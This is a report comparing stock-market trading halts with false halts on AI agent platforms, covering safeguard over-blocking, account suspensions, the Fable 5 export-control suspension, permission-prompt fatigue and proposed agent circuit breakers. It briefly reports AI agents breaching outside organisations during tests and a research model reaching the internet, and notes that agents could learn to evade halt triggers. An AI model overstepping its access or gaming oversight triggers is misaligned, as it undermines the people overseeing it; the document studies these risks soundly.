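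Anthropic deliberately causes some false halts. Its classifiers for Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model in June 2026, block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being dangerous. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as a safety margin, much larger than for any earlier model. The company expected the margin to frustrate users and accepted this so that it could offer the model's other abilities widely. This is defensible if the potential harm is severe enough, but Anthropic has not published the share of harmless requests that the margin blocks, so outsiders cannot judge how much it disrupts legitimate use.

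The clearest false halt came from a faulty update to OpenAI's Codex. The version released on 9 July 2026 gave its automatic reviewer new instructions, and the reviewer began to treat ordinary uploads of code to a developer's own private storage as attempts to steal data. *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI restored the old instructions on 13 July. OpenAI's release notes attributed the problem to the change in instructions. Vaughan also found at least ten user reports of false cybersecurity flags between April and July. These reports provide little basis for estimating the rate of false flags, because most users who encounter one probably never report it.

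The safeguard itself was faulty, as with the wrong price bands of June 2024. A low average false-positive rate measured before the update would not have predicted the fault.

### Suspended accounts

Halts can also apply to a whole account, so one suspicious user can cause many others to lose access. OpenAI may temporarily withdraw some models from an organisation if suspicious cybersecurity activity in its traffic passes a set threshold. How many users this affects depends on whether the organisation labels each request with an identifier for the person behind it.

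Suppose a company runs agents for 2,000 customers through one OpenAI account, and one customer starts probing other people's servers. If the company does not use identifiers that distinguish its customers, OpenAI may cut off the whole company, including the 1,999 customers who did nothing wrong. If it does use them, OpenAI may be able to suspend only the one customer, after a human review and warnings. Cutting off the whole company is excessive, though the company shares some responsibility if it knew about the identifiers and did not use them.

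A suspended organisation receives a specific error code, so its software can tell that retrying is pointless. An unexplained stop is much harder to handle. On 10 March 2026, several users reported that GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex had stopped working in Codex, though both had worked the day before. *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's forum, lists free and paid plans among those affected. Users saw only an error that the model was not supported with a ChatGPT account, while older models still worked.

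The cause of that stoppage cannot be determined from the available evidence. It may have been a technical fault, a change in what the plans included or a safeguard. A safeguard is the least likely of the three, since one of the affected users had activated a paid account that same day and had no history for a classifier to flag. The cause of a sudden rate limit is also hard to identify, because the customer sees a refusal whether the provider is short of computing capacity, suspects abuse or has changed its terms.

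### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected security partners. Three days later the US government placed both under export controls. According to Anthropic's statement, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time and did not explain the security concern in any detail. It barred all foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone but kept its other models available.

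Access returned on 1 July, a little over 18 days after the halt began on the evening of 12 June. Press accounts of its length range from two weeks (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*) to 19 days (McCann, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). Some US organisations regained Mythos 5 earlier, after the government approved this on 26 June. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services waited longer.

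The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon and found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. The researchers had also obtained one working demonstration of an attack, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce it, including its small Haiku 4.5. If this is right, the suspension prevented very little harm, because anyone could have done the same with another model. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reported that the company had seen no evidence of a broad failure of its safeguards.

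Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and it ran the tests itself. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, also tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If the government thought the old safeguards were strong, it had little reason to keep the model offline for 18 days. Officials may have known less on 12 June, when they had a report of a bypass in a very capable model and perhaps no comparison with weaker ones. A halt of a day or two to make that comparison would have been easy to defend.

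The scope was excessive, whatever one thinks of the trigger. The order was aimed at foreign nationals, but it also cut off every American customer because the company could not tell the two groups apart. An identity check prepared in advance could have limited the damage, though it would still have excluded many harmless users.

The losses to customers are less clear, and Anthropic published no estimate of the work that the suspension interrupted. Anyone with an agent at work on Fable 5 that evening lost the model partway through the task, with no time to save the agent's progress or finish a transaction. Few companies had probably built much on a model that had been available for three days, and older models could take over many tasks. The lack of a return date made planning difficult. Tech Jack Solutions (2026), a small consultancy site, corrected an earlier report about the models' return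 and on 22 June advised companies to plan for continued unavailability.

The return did not fully restore the earlier service. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it admitted that the classifier also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Blocked requests now go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Until 7 July, subscribers could spend only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, and after that they needed credits to use it. The new classifier therefore now causes more small false halts in order to block a technique that, on Anthropic's own evidence, posed little danger.

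Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for rating such bypasses, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It rates a bypass on four criteria: how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The June bypass would score low on the first criterion. Such a scale could have given officials a reason to wait or to order a shorter halt, but only if the government had agreed to use it.

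### Pauses after real breaches

OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses in summer 2026 followed real breaches, so they show what is lost in a justified halt. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during security tests. It then stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

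OpenAI first paused all internal use of its most advanced models that could run code or reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned training run was still on hold when Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported the pauses on 19 August. A significant number of other projects were waiting for engineers to move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said the stricter standards had caused "significant costs and delays" to its research. The pause also delayed safety research, which the company moved to the new systems first.

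The new monitoring also adds an estimated 20% to the computing used by the activity it covers. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern coming to light, and staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This rule is sensible where the possible harm is large, but whether a false alert halts work depends on how quickly staff can investigate it. A serious alert that takes an hour to prove false stops the work for at least half an hour.

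The September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet on the 20th. OpenAI stopped that training run. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reported that the company then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. The pause was broad but not obviously excessive, because the safety case for the run had depended on the model being unable to reach the live internet. Once that assumption proved wrong, OpenAI could no longer rely on the same controls elsewhere. OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model involved.

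OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That count seems to start with the first stopped run. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the wider pause began within hours of another disclosure on 25 September. The wider pause therefore probably lasted about six days. It seems not to have interrupted service to customers, since what resumed was training and internal use, but it may have affected them indirectly by delaying releases.

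The best evidence that the September pause was justified is what OpenAI learned during it. The company set teams of agents to attack its own defences, and they found previously unknown flaws, which it then fixed. One was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web relies on, so fixing it also helped people who had never used an OpenAI product. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside safety groups, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this. In the laboratory runs too, a halt helped when people could learn something useful before it ended.

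Controls added after a justified halt can still be too strict. OpenAI withdrew an internal model and later restored it for limited use. It told IT Brief New Zealand that it had made the first version of the new controls intentionally conservative and had since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It expects to "hit pause" again as new problems appear.

### Missing counts and definitions

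No provider publishes a count of its false halts, and the published rates measure different things. Anthropic's 0.4% is the share of harmless tool calls that auto mode blocked. OpenAI's 0.9% is the share of requests to leave the sandbox that its reviewer refused, with users' approval as the standard. The seven refusals in OpenAI's illustration are 1% of the 720 actions that needed review but 0.07% of all 10,000 actions. Both figures are correct, so a company could make its rate look lower by counting all actions instead of only those that needed review.

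The rates also don't measure how much each false block disrupts an agent's work. No published figure separates blocks that an agent gets past with a single retry from blocks that end its task, though the latter matter far more. The exchanges' annual report on trading pauses has gaps, but it at least lists how many pauses there were and in which kinds of security.

Providers also have not agreed on what counts as a halt. Permission requests and delays for extra checks stop the agent, but a switch to a weaker model does not. Automatic reviewers have removed the great majority of false halts on coding agents if permission requests are counted. If only terminated sessions and suspended accounts count, nobody outside the companies knows whether false halts are becoming more or less common.

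## Surveys and behavioural studies of trust after false alarms

A false halt does more harm than the lost time alone if people respond by ignoring later alarms, switching the safeguard off or taking their money elsewhere. Investors who lost faith in ETFs after 24 August 2015 could easily switch to mutual funds, which can hold the same shares. Investors buy and sell mutual funds once a day at net asset value, so a thin order book can't push a fund's price far below the value of its holdings.

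### Investors after the ETF halts

Two weeks after the halts, the broker Cantor Fitzgerald surveyed its clients and other firms in the market. Browne (2015), who ran its ETF trading, reported the answers in a letter to the SEC. Asked whether regulators should consider a reopening process that gives investors a single price across all exchanges after a halt, 82% of respondents said yes and 17% said no. The letter doesn't give the number of replies, but at least 29 respondents must have answered the question on market makers, because 97% called them essential and no smaller group can produce that percentage.

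The respondents were mainly asset managers, fund sponsors, trading firms and exchange officials. They thought the price bands had prevented a significant number of clearly erroneous trades but had also slowed the recovery, and that five minutes was too short for the underlying shares to settle. They also thought small investors had a poor experience that day. This was the professionals' impression of other people's trust, and none of the published questions covered whether anyone trusted ETFs less afterwards.

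Fund flows are better evidence, because they record what investors did. According to ETF Trends' *ETFGI* (2015), investors withdrew a net $6.4 billion from US equity ETFs and similar products in August 2015, after adding an average of nearly $13 billion a month from January to July. Inflows to bond and other funds more than made up for this, so the whole industry gained $2.4 billion. The withdrawals came to about 0.3% of the industry's assets, which the research firm ETFGI (2015) put at $2.03 trillion at the end of the month. The monthly figure also includes the three weeks before the halts, and the S&P 500 fell 6% over the month, so many investors would have sold shares whether or not they held them through ETFs.

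*Aug. 24, 2015 Flash Crash Part Of Wall St. History* (Roy, 2016) reported that US ETF assets had reached a record of more than $2.4 trillion a year after the halts. That was a rise of about 18%, partly due to higher share prices. Roy concluded that the episode did little or nothing to hold the industry back, which fits these figures, though he wrote for a website owned by a large ETF exchange.

The record total shows that one bad morning did not drive investors away. It is much weaker evidence of what frequent false halts would do, because most holders of ETFs were probably not trading that morning and may never have noticed a halt. An analyst quoted by InvestmentNews in November 2015 thought investors were not yet frightened, but expected them to stop using ETFs if they kept getting hurt.

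### Compliance and reliance

Investors can lose trust in trading halts and still keep their money in a fund. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, distinguish two kinds of behaviour. Compliance is acting on an alarm when it sounds, and reliance is carrying on without checking while the alarm is silent. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* stresses that both terms describe what people do and assume nothing about what they feel.

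On an agent platform, users comply with a permission request when they stop to consider it, and they rely on the safeguard when they leave the agent to work alone because no request has appeared.

In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed dangers should reduce only reliance. On the invented platform, only 1.9% of the sensitive alarm's warnings were correct, but just one of the 994,901 sessions it let through was harmful. A sensible user would doubt each warning but have almost no reason to worry when the alarm stayed silent.

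### An experiment with a faulty alarm

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006; journal version 2007) tested whether people make this distinction. Each of 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. If the gauge left its safe range, the student had to press a key as fast as possible. After practice, there were 80 trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge failed in half of them.

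One group of eight students had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never went off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both faulty alarms were therefore right in 60% of trials, and the students knew in advance which kind of mistake to expect.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Many false alarms | Many misses |
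|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to report a failure, all trials | 0.82 | 0.42 | 1.91 | 0.88 |
| Seconds to report a failure after a correct alarm | none sounded | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |
| Correct alarms the student agreed with | none sounded | 96% | 93% | 100% |

The students who had many false alarms still agreed with 93% of the correct alarms, but took about four times as long to do so as the students with a perfect alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also accepted about a third of the false alarms. Overall, they detected failures less accurately than students who had no alarm.

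The participants who got false alarms also relied on their alarm less, although it never missed a failure. They could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick in the seconds before anything happened, but their average tracking error in that time was 243, compared with 98 in the group with a perfect alarm and 131 in the group with no alarm. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to see the whole system as unreliable.

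They conclude that false alarms do more damage than misses. This holds for the gauge task, but on the tracking task the difference between the two faulty alarms (243 against 182) was not statistically significant. The groups were also very small, and one student's results had to be left out. False alarms made up a smaller share of all alarms than they would on most platforms, since 40 of the 72 alarms (56%) were correct.

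Experiments with drivers give less consistent results. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were fairly reliable. The paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied less with a system prone to false alarms, and others in which compliance hardly changed with the false-alarm rate. In one study, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

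Ignoring an imperfect alarm can be a mistake. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* notes that most studies find that people use alarm systems too little. They trust their own judgement when the alarm is more accurate, so the person and the alarm together often do worse than the alarm alone.

### Alarms in intensive care

Intensive care nurses work with unreliable alarms every day. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites an average of 950 to 987 alarms per patient per day, about 40 an hour, of which 70.8% were valid and 15.3% false. *Associations of alarm fatigue with occupational burnout and sleep quality* cites studies in which 85% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the second range includes valid alarms that require no action, such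 as one triggered when a patient's oxygen level dips for a few seconds and recovers. Such an alarm also counts as false by the standard for false halts.

Alarm fatigue is a dulled response to alarms after too many of them. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, a survey in government hospitals in Makkah, Saudi Arabia, found that nurses in units with frequent false alarms often disabled alarms and lost confidence in them. Disabling an alarm is more serious than any response in the student experiment, where nobody could switch the alarm off. But the survey was done at a single point in time, so it can't show that the false alarms came first, and nurses in the busiest units may have both more false alarms and less patience.

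*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital and found no significant difference in alarm fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer. If the number of alarms caused the fatigue, nurses who worked more days should have had more of it. But a survey this small could easily have missed a moderate difference, and a few shifts with a thousand alarms each may be enough to cause fatigue.

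*The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review, describes a study by Bi and colleagues in which alarm fatigue fell after nurses learned to manage alarms, including by setting them for each patient. False alarms also fell, so the study does not show whether the training itself or the drop in false alarms reduced fatigue. The review also cites evidence that nurses often leave the default settings unchanged, which would make the manufacturer's choice of threshold matter more than any training.

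### Permission prompts

Users of coding agents see a milder version of the same problem. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it had reported earlier. They reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, so they are willing to refuse when the question seems worth their time. This is good evidence that users pay less attention to permission prompts, but it isn't conclusive, because a plan for a whole task is also more likely than a single command to contain something they dislike.

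The best evidence that prompts wear people down comes from Anthropic's experiment with the planted dangerous command. Testers refused it about 17% of the time early in a session but only about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts. By then at most one prompt in 51 had been the planted one, a precision of at most about 2%, close to that of the invented platform's sensitive alarm. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the moment for the dangerous command at random. If it did not, the testers who had clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier than the others.

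Many users reduce the number of prompts themselves. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The share who had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command was 62%. That figure can include someone who only stopped false alarms by exempting a harmless test command, as well as someone who removed the safeguard by using bypass mode. A quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode.

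These are the company's own figures, published to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly prompts work. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives an outside view from 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them, or 28%, the user had let the agent act without asking. According to the paper, these users accept the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

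About 25% of Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, so the 28% found among damage reports is hardly higher than in ordinary use and does not show that automatic approval is dangerous. The comparison is crude, since the users and probably the products differ, and some reports may not mention the setting. Measuring the risk would require counting the sessions with automatic approval in which nothing went wrong.

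Fewer prompts do not necessarily make people more careful with the ones that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people without a software background to supervise a simulated day in which an agent took 18 actions, such as sending messages or spending money. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action. A second first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, and a third left the decisions to an automatic reviewer.

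The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9. But the people who wrote them blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with about 60% in the group asked to approve every action. The rule writers had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", and then usually said yes when asked. They explicitly approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in their group.

If fatigue were the only reason for careless approvals, the group with fewer prompts should have done better. But a day of 18 actions may be too short for anyone to get tired, and the designs differed in more than the number of prompts. People who have just written their own rules may also assume that the rules protect them, and so rely on them too much.

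### Tired of prompts or wary of the agent

Needless stops and agents' mistakes both damage trust, but users tired of needless stops loosen the safeguard, while users whose agent has just deleted the wrong folder tighten it. A platform whose customers complain about trust needs to know which is the cause, because removing prompts would help in the first case and make the second worse.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found signs of both. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. The survey had no question about the cause of each habit, so the last column of the table is an inference.

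| Answer | Share | Likelier cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approves requests by default | 20.6% | Too many needless prompts |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% | Needless prompts, or growing trust in the agent |
| Refuses to give blanket permission | 22.4% | Doubts about the agent |
| Sometimes doubts what agents claim to be doing | 62.6% | Doubts about the agent |
| Reviews the agent's changes by hand | 73.9% | Doubts about the agent, or ordinary care |

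Doubts about the agent are clearly more common in this sample than default approval. The same person can show both, clicking through the prompts without reading them and then checking the finished work line by line. One interviewee explained that reading everything would defeat the purpose of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". That user relies on the final review rather than the prompts. This works for code that the user can restore, but the review comes too late once an email or a payment has been sent.

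The figures are self-reported. Given how seldom Anthropic's testers noticed a dangerous command, some of the 47.7% who said they read requests carefully are probably mistaken. Salerno and colleagues also recruited partly through their own contacts and online forums, so the sample may contain a larger share of enthusiasts than a typical company does.

Default approval can also reflect trust the agent has earned. In the same survey, 57.0% said they were more likely to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a similar pattern in an Anthropic study, where new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and experienced users did so more often. People who disliked the agent would have left before becoming experienced, which exaggerates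 the trend.

None of these studies followed customers who cancelled a subscription or companies that dropped an agent project, so they cannot show how much business a platform loses through needless stops. They do show users staying with the product and weakening its safeguards. Gusto switched to auto mode because the constant prompts were pushing its engineers towards turning off all permission checks.

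### Halts that users welcome

A stop can also raise trust if users can see what it is for. One interviewee in Salerno and colleagues' study described an agent that asked for permission to delete the computer's main drive. A prompt like that gives the user a reason to trust the prompts more, even if they trust the agent less.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) tested whether people mind being stopped mid-task. Its 48 participants used one agent that paused for confirmation at points chosen by a model and another that asked only at the end. The pauses reduced the total time, most of all when the agent made an early mistake, because the user could correct it before later steps built on it. Thirty-nine participants preferred the pauses, seven preferred a single check at the end and two had no preference. Seventy-seven per cent disagreed that the pauses had disrupted their work.

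This is encouraging for well-timed stops, but the participants had mistakes to catch, so many of the pauses were useful. If the agent had seldom made mistakes, the same pauses would have seemed like needless interruptions. The study also measured which version people preferred after a short session, which is weaker evidence than whether they would leave the pauses on for a month. Participants preferred more checks for important tasks, such as planning a trip, and only a final check for trivial ones, such as adding groceries to a shopping cart.

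A clear explanation should help as well. In 31 of the 290 reports of damaged files, the prompt had shown the user a command without its effect on the files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but by approving it the user allows whatever the script contains. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary language, but participants still approved many actions that nobody had asked for. Neither experiment tested explanations for stopping a harmless task, so neither shows whether an explanation can win back trust after a false halt.

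## Which market lessons apply to agent platforms

US exchanges have been correcting their halt rules for more than a decade, and five of the corrections are worth testing for platform operators: checking the baseline that a trigger compares against, not tightening thresholds during a recovery, treating a return to normal differently from a departure from it, coordinating reopenings, and not halting one part of a system while the parts that depend on it keep running. Each has a counterpart on agent platforms, but trades and agents' tasks differ in ways that limit the comparison.

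### How agents' tasks differ from trades

One halt rule can cover thousands of securities because every share has a price in dollars, but agents' tasks have no common measure. An operator has to use stand-ins such as tool calls per minute or money spent, which show little about whether an agent is editing the right file. Each security also has a listing exchange that decides when trading resumes, whereas a company whose workflow runs across three providers has nobody to tell it when all three are working again.

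A trading halt stops an order before it has taken effect, but an agent's task may already be half done when the agent is halted. A platform can therefore often avoid a lot of trouble by letting the agent finish its current step first, while an exchange gains little from choosing the exact second of a halt.

Agents can also do much more harm than a mispriced trade. A bad trade moves money from one investor to another, and the exchange may cancel it. An agent that deletes a company's only copy of its records causes a loss that can't be undone and benefits nobody. Under the threshold formula, if a false halt costs $200 and the possible loss is $5,000, halting is worthwhile once the probability of harm exceeds about 4%. If the possible loss is $5 million, the threshold falls to about 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000. An operator facing losses that large should accept far more false halts than an exchange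 would.

That argument covers only the actions that could cause such a loss. An operator who applies the same threshold to every file edit will stop much harmless work. Users will then switch the safeguard off, as many users of coding agents already do, and the dangerous actions will go unchecked too.

### Checking the baseline

Trading pauses in US securities fell sharply after exchanges stopped basing the day's first reference price on opening quotes. The equivalent baseline on an agent platform is usually a record of normal activity, such as how many emails an agent sends in an hour.

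*Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) describes how such a baseline can fail. Its system splits an agent in two when the agent's load stays above a threshold for three readings in a row. An early version set the threshold at the 95th percentile of all readings so far and recalculated it with each new reading. Under sustained overload, the threshold rose with the load, so the system never split the agent. Suppose the load is 10 for 20 readings, then jumps to 100 and stays there. By the third high reading, 3 of the 23 readings are at 100, so the 95th percentile is also 100 and the load no longer exceeds it. The developers now calculate the threshold from the first 20 readings and keep it fixed.

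The reference price for US shares also follows the market, so trading in a share that falls slowly may never pause. This is reasonable, because the latest price is usually the best estimate of a share's value. The same rule would work poorly for an agent whose behaviour slowly gets worse, because its latest behaviour would become the standard for judging what it does next.

A frozen baseline causes false halts when an agent's normal workload changes. If an accounts agent pays 40 invoices on its first day and the operator sets a daily limit of 60, the agent will halt at the end of the month, when 400 are due. An exchange can fall back on yesterday's closing price because it is trading the same share today, but an agent may have a completely different job. Its baseline has to come from similar tasks at similar times, and a new agent has no such history.

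If the customer sets the limit, the platform doesn't have to guess what is normal, but the limit can go out of date. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the example of a purchasing agent authorised to spend $20,000. During several days of negotiations, the company cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. The report recommends that an agent seek confirmation before it commits to the deal. The same check would prevent a false halt if the company had raised the limit instead.

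### Thresholds during a recovery

On 24 August 2015, most of the halts triggered by rising prices came after the price bands narrowed at 9:45. An agent platform can make the same mistake by lowering its limits after an incident, just when agents have work to catch up on.

Suppose an agent normally makes 60 requests a minute against a limit of 100, and a 30-minute halt leaves it with 1,800 overdue requests. At 90 requests a minute, it catches up in an hour. But if the operator has lowered the limit to 80 as a precaution, that rate triggers another halt within the first minute.

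The comparison fails when the original incident was real. An attacker who has broken into a platform may still have working passwords after it reopens, whereas the market did not become more dangerous at 9:45. The operator then has good reason to tighten checks on the kind of action that caused the harm, but a lower limit on all activity mostly catches agents with a backlog. Even targeted checks can raise more false alarms. The classifier that Anthropic added before restoring Fable 5 also flagged more harmless requests.

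### Telling a recovery from a new problem

Many of the halts on 24 August interrupted a recovery. The equivalent on an agent platform is a halt that interrupts a repair. Suppose an agent wrongly charges 500 customers and the operator runs a program to refund them. If a fraud alarm for unusual refunds stops the program after 20, the other 480 customers wait longer for their money.

An exchange can judge whether a fund's price is recovering by comparing it with the independent value of the fund's basket. A platform usually has no such measure, and an attacker could disguise theft as refunds or the deletion of evidence as tidying up. But the platform can check refunds against its own records. If each refund matches an earlier charge in amount and recipient, the program can continue at any speed, and a person can review any that don't match.

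An agent can also look normal before it has recovered. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs by groups of agents. In about a third of them, something detected the fault, but no response removed the faulty state. A fund has recovered once it trades at a fair price, but an agent may work smoothly after a halt while still relying on a false belief from long before the halt.

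The study also found that local checkpoints would have helped in few of the runs, probably because most faults entered early and a recent checkpoint would already contain them. Its sample includes only failures, not runs that were successfully repaired after a fault was detected, so it can't show how often repairs work. It does show that an operator should check an agent's assumptions before resuming it.

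### Reopening together

Since 2017, other US venues have had to wait for the listing exchange's auction before they resume trading in a paused security. *ContinuityBench* (2026) shows what can happen on an AI service without such coordination. When the main model provider failed, the software moved 100 simultaneous requests to a backup, which accepted a handful and refused the rest. Every refused request was retried after exactly two seconds, so the retries kept arriving together until the backup was locked out completely.

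The paper's remedy is to space out the retries with growing, random delays. Even then, at the paper's example limit of 15 requests a minute, 100 requests take nearly seven minutes.

A platform needs to prioritize agents' requests because they do not offset each other as buy and sell orders do in an auction. A sensible order would be to finish or undo half-done transactions first, then do work with a deadline, then start new jobs.

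Someone must also have the authority to impose that order. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings. If one organisation controls all the agents, it can decide. Several organisations may instead share a marketplace with agreed rules, which could include rules for restarting. On the open internet, no central party can enforce a shutdown, so presumably none could enforce a common restart either. Without an equivalent of the listing exchange, an operator there can do little more than pace its own agents.

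### Halting the parts that depend on each other

On 24 August, many funds began trading before the shares they held did, so market makers had to guess what the funds were worth. A platform creates a similar problem when it halts one agent but lets others wait for it, retry or hire a replacement. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that stopping an agent safely requires a reliable record of every process it has started or handed to other agents.

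Finding the agents that depend on a halted one is harder than finding linked securities. An exchange can learn in advance which shares a fund holds, but agents often choose their partners during a task, and some of the work may be running on another company's systems. Halting the whole chain also carries a risk that markets do not face, because any agent in it may be partway through something irreversible. A milder rule would let dependent agents finish their current step but not start anything that needs the halted agent's result.

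### Proposed circuit breakers for agents

Several papers propose automatic halts for interacting agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that regulators could require them in safety-critical areas and cites the 2010 flash crash as a precedent. Tomašev and colleagues would build them into controlled marketplaces where agents deal with each other. The survey *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (2026) considers how trading halts would have to change if the traders were learning agents.

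| Proposal | Trigger | Response | On false triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* | Behaviour outside set thresholds | Pause interactions or return agents to earlier strategies | Offers no test for a mistaken pause |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Surges in transactions, one group taking unusual resources, rapid creation of new tools | Higher fees or rate limits first, up to a pause of all non-essential activity | Calls for a safe way to resume if the halt proves unwarranted |
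| Reid and colleagues | Rates of action, spending and tool use per agent; many agents switching at once | Hard limits, slower trading or a pause | Calls setting the thresholds "non-trivial" |
| *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* | Order flow, liquidity and signs of coordination as well as price | Trading halt | Warns mainly of agents that avoid or exploit the trigger |

The graded response that Tomašev and colleagues propose is the best protection against false halts in this group, because a mistake at the lowest level only makes some agents slower or more expensive to run. The top level is riskier because activity resumes fully only after somebody has classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. A false halt would last as long as the investigation, and the proposal sets no time limit. The operator would also have to decide beforehand which work is essential, and this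 can depend on the date. A payroll run may be essential on the 30th of the month but not on the 10th.

Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace that shows how hard it is to choose a trigger for a halt. One energy supplier cuts its price slightly, and thousands of customers' agents switch to it at once. The supplier raises its price to cope, so the agents all move to the next cheapest supplier, which then raises its price too. A halt on mass switching would break the cycle, but the first wave of switching is ordinary competition, and halting it would keep customers with more expensive suppliers. An early halt is therefore likely to be false, while a late one may come after the cycle has done its damage.

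Two of their other suggestions avoid some of this difficulty. A compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction slows the cycle without anyone having to judge whether it is harmful. A clearance period, during which either side can still cancel, would make an agent's purchase more like a trader's unfilled order. Both also slow honest transactions, and neither helps if the seller has already shipped the goods.

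Agents may also learn where the trigger is. According to the finance survey, they could trade just below it or profit from predictable price moves after a halt. Tomašev and colleagues would hide monitoring details from the agents for this reason. Secrecy makes false halts harder to avoid, because an honest agent that doesn't know the limit can't slow down before reaching it. It also creates the kind of uncertainty that made market makers cut their bids on 24 August. An operator could publish how long halts last and how to appeal while keeping the triggers private, although agents could exploit a predictable reopening.

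*Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) discusses a harsher measure than a pause, in which regulators revoke the digital credentials that prove a rule-breaking agent's identity or record. A mistaken revocation would probably be harder to repair than a mistaken pause. Other agents may refuse to deal with the agent while its credentials are revoked, and some may not notice when the regulator restores them.

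### The software circuit breaker

Software engineers have a milder alternative to a full stop, with a long history of use. The software circuit breaker is a small program that sits between a caller and a service it depends on. Fowler (2014), in *Circuit Breaker*, gives the standard description. The breaker has three states, named after those of an electrical circuit:

- **Closed:** calls go through as normal while the breaker counts failures.
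- **Open:** after too many failures, the breaker rejects every call immediately, so callers don't waste time waiting and the service gets some relief.
- **Half-open:** after a set time, the breaker lets through one or a few trial calls. If they succeed, it closes again, and if they fail, it returns to the open state.

The half-open state keeps a flood of requests from overwhelming a service that has just recovered, according to Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*. But a security that reopens after a halt faces all its waiting orders at once.

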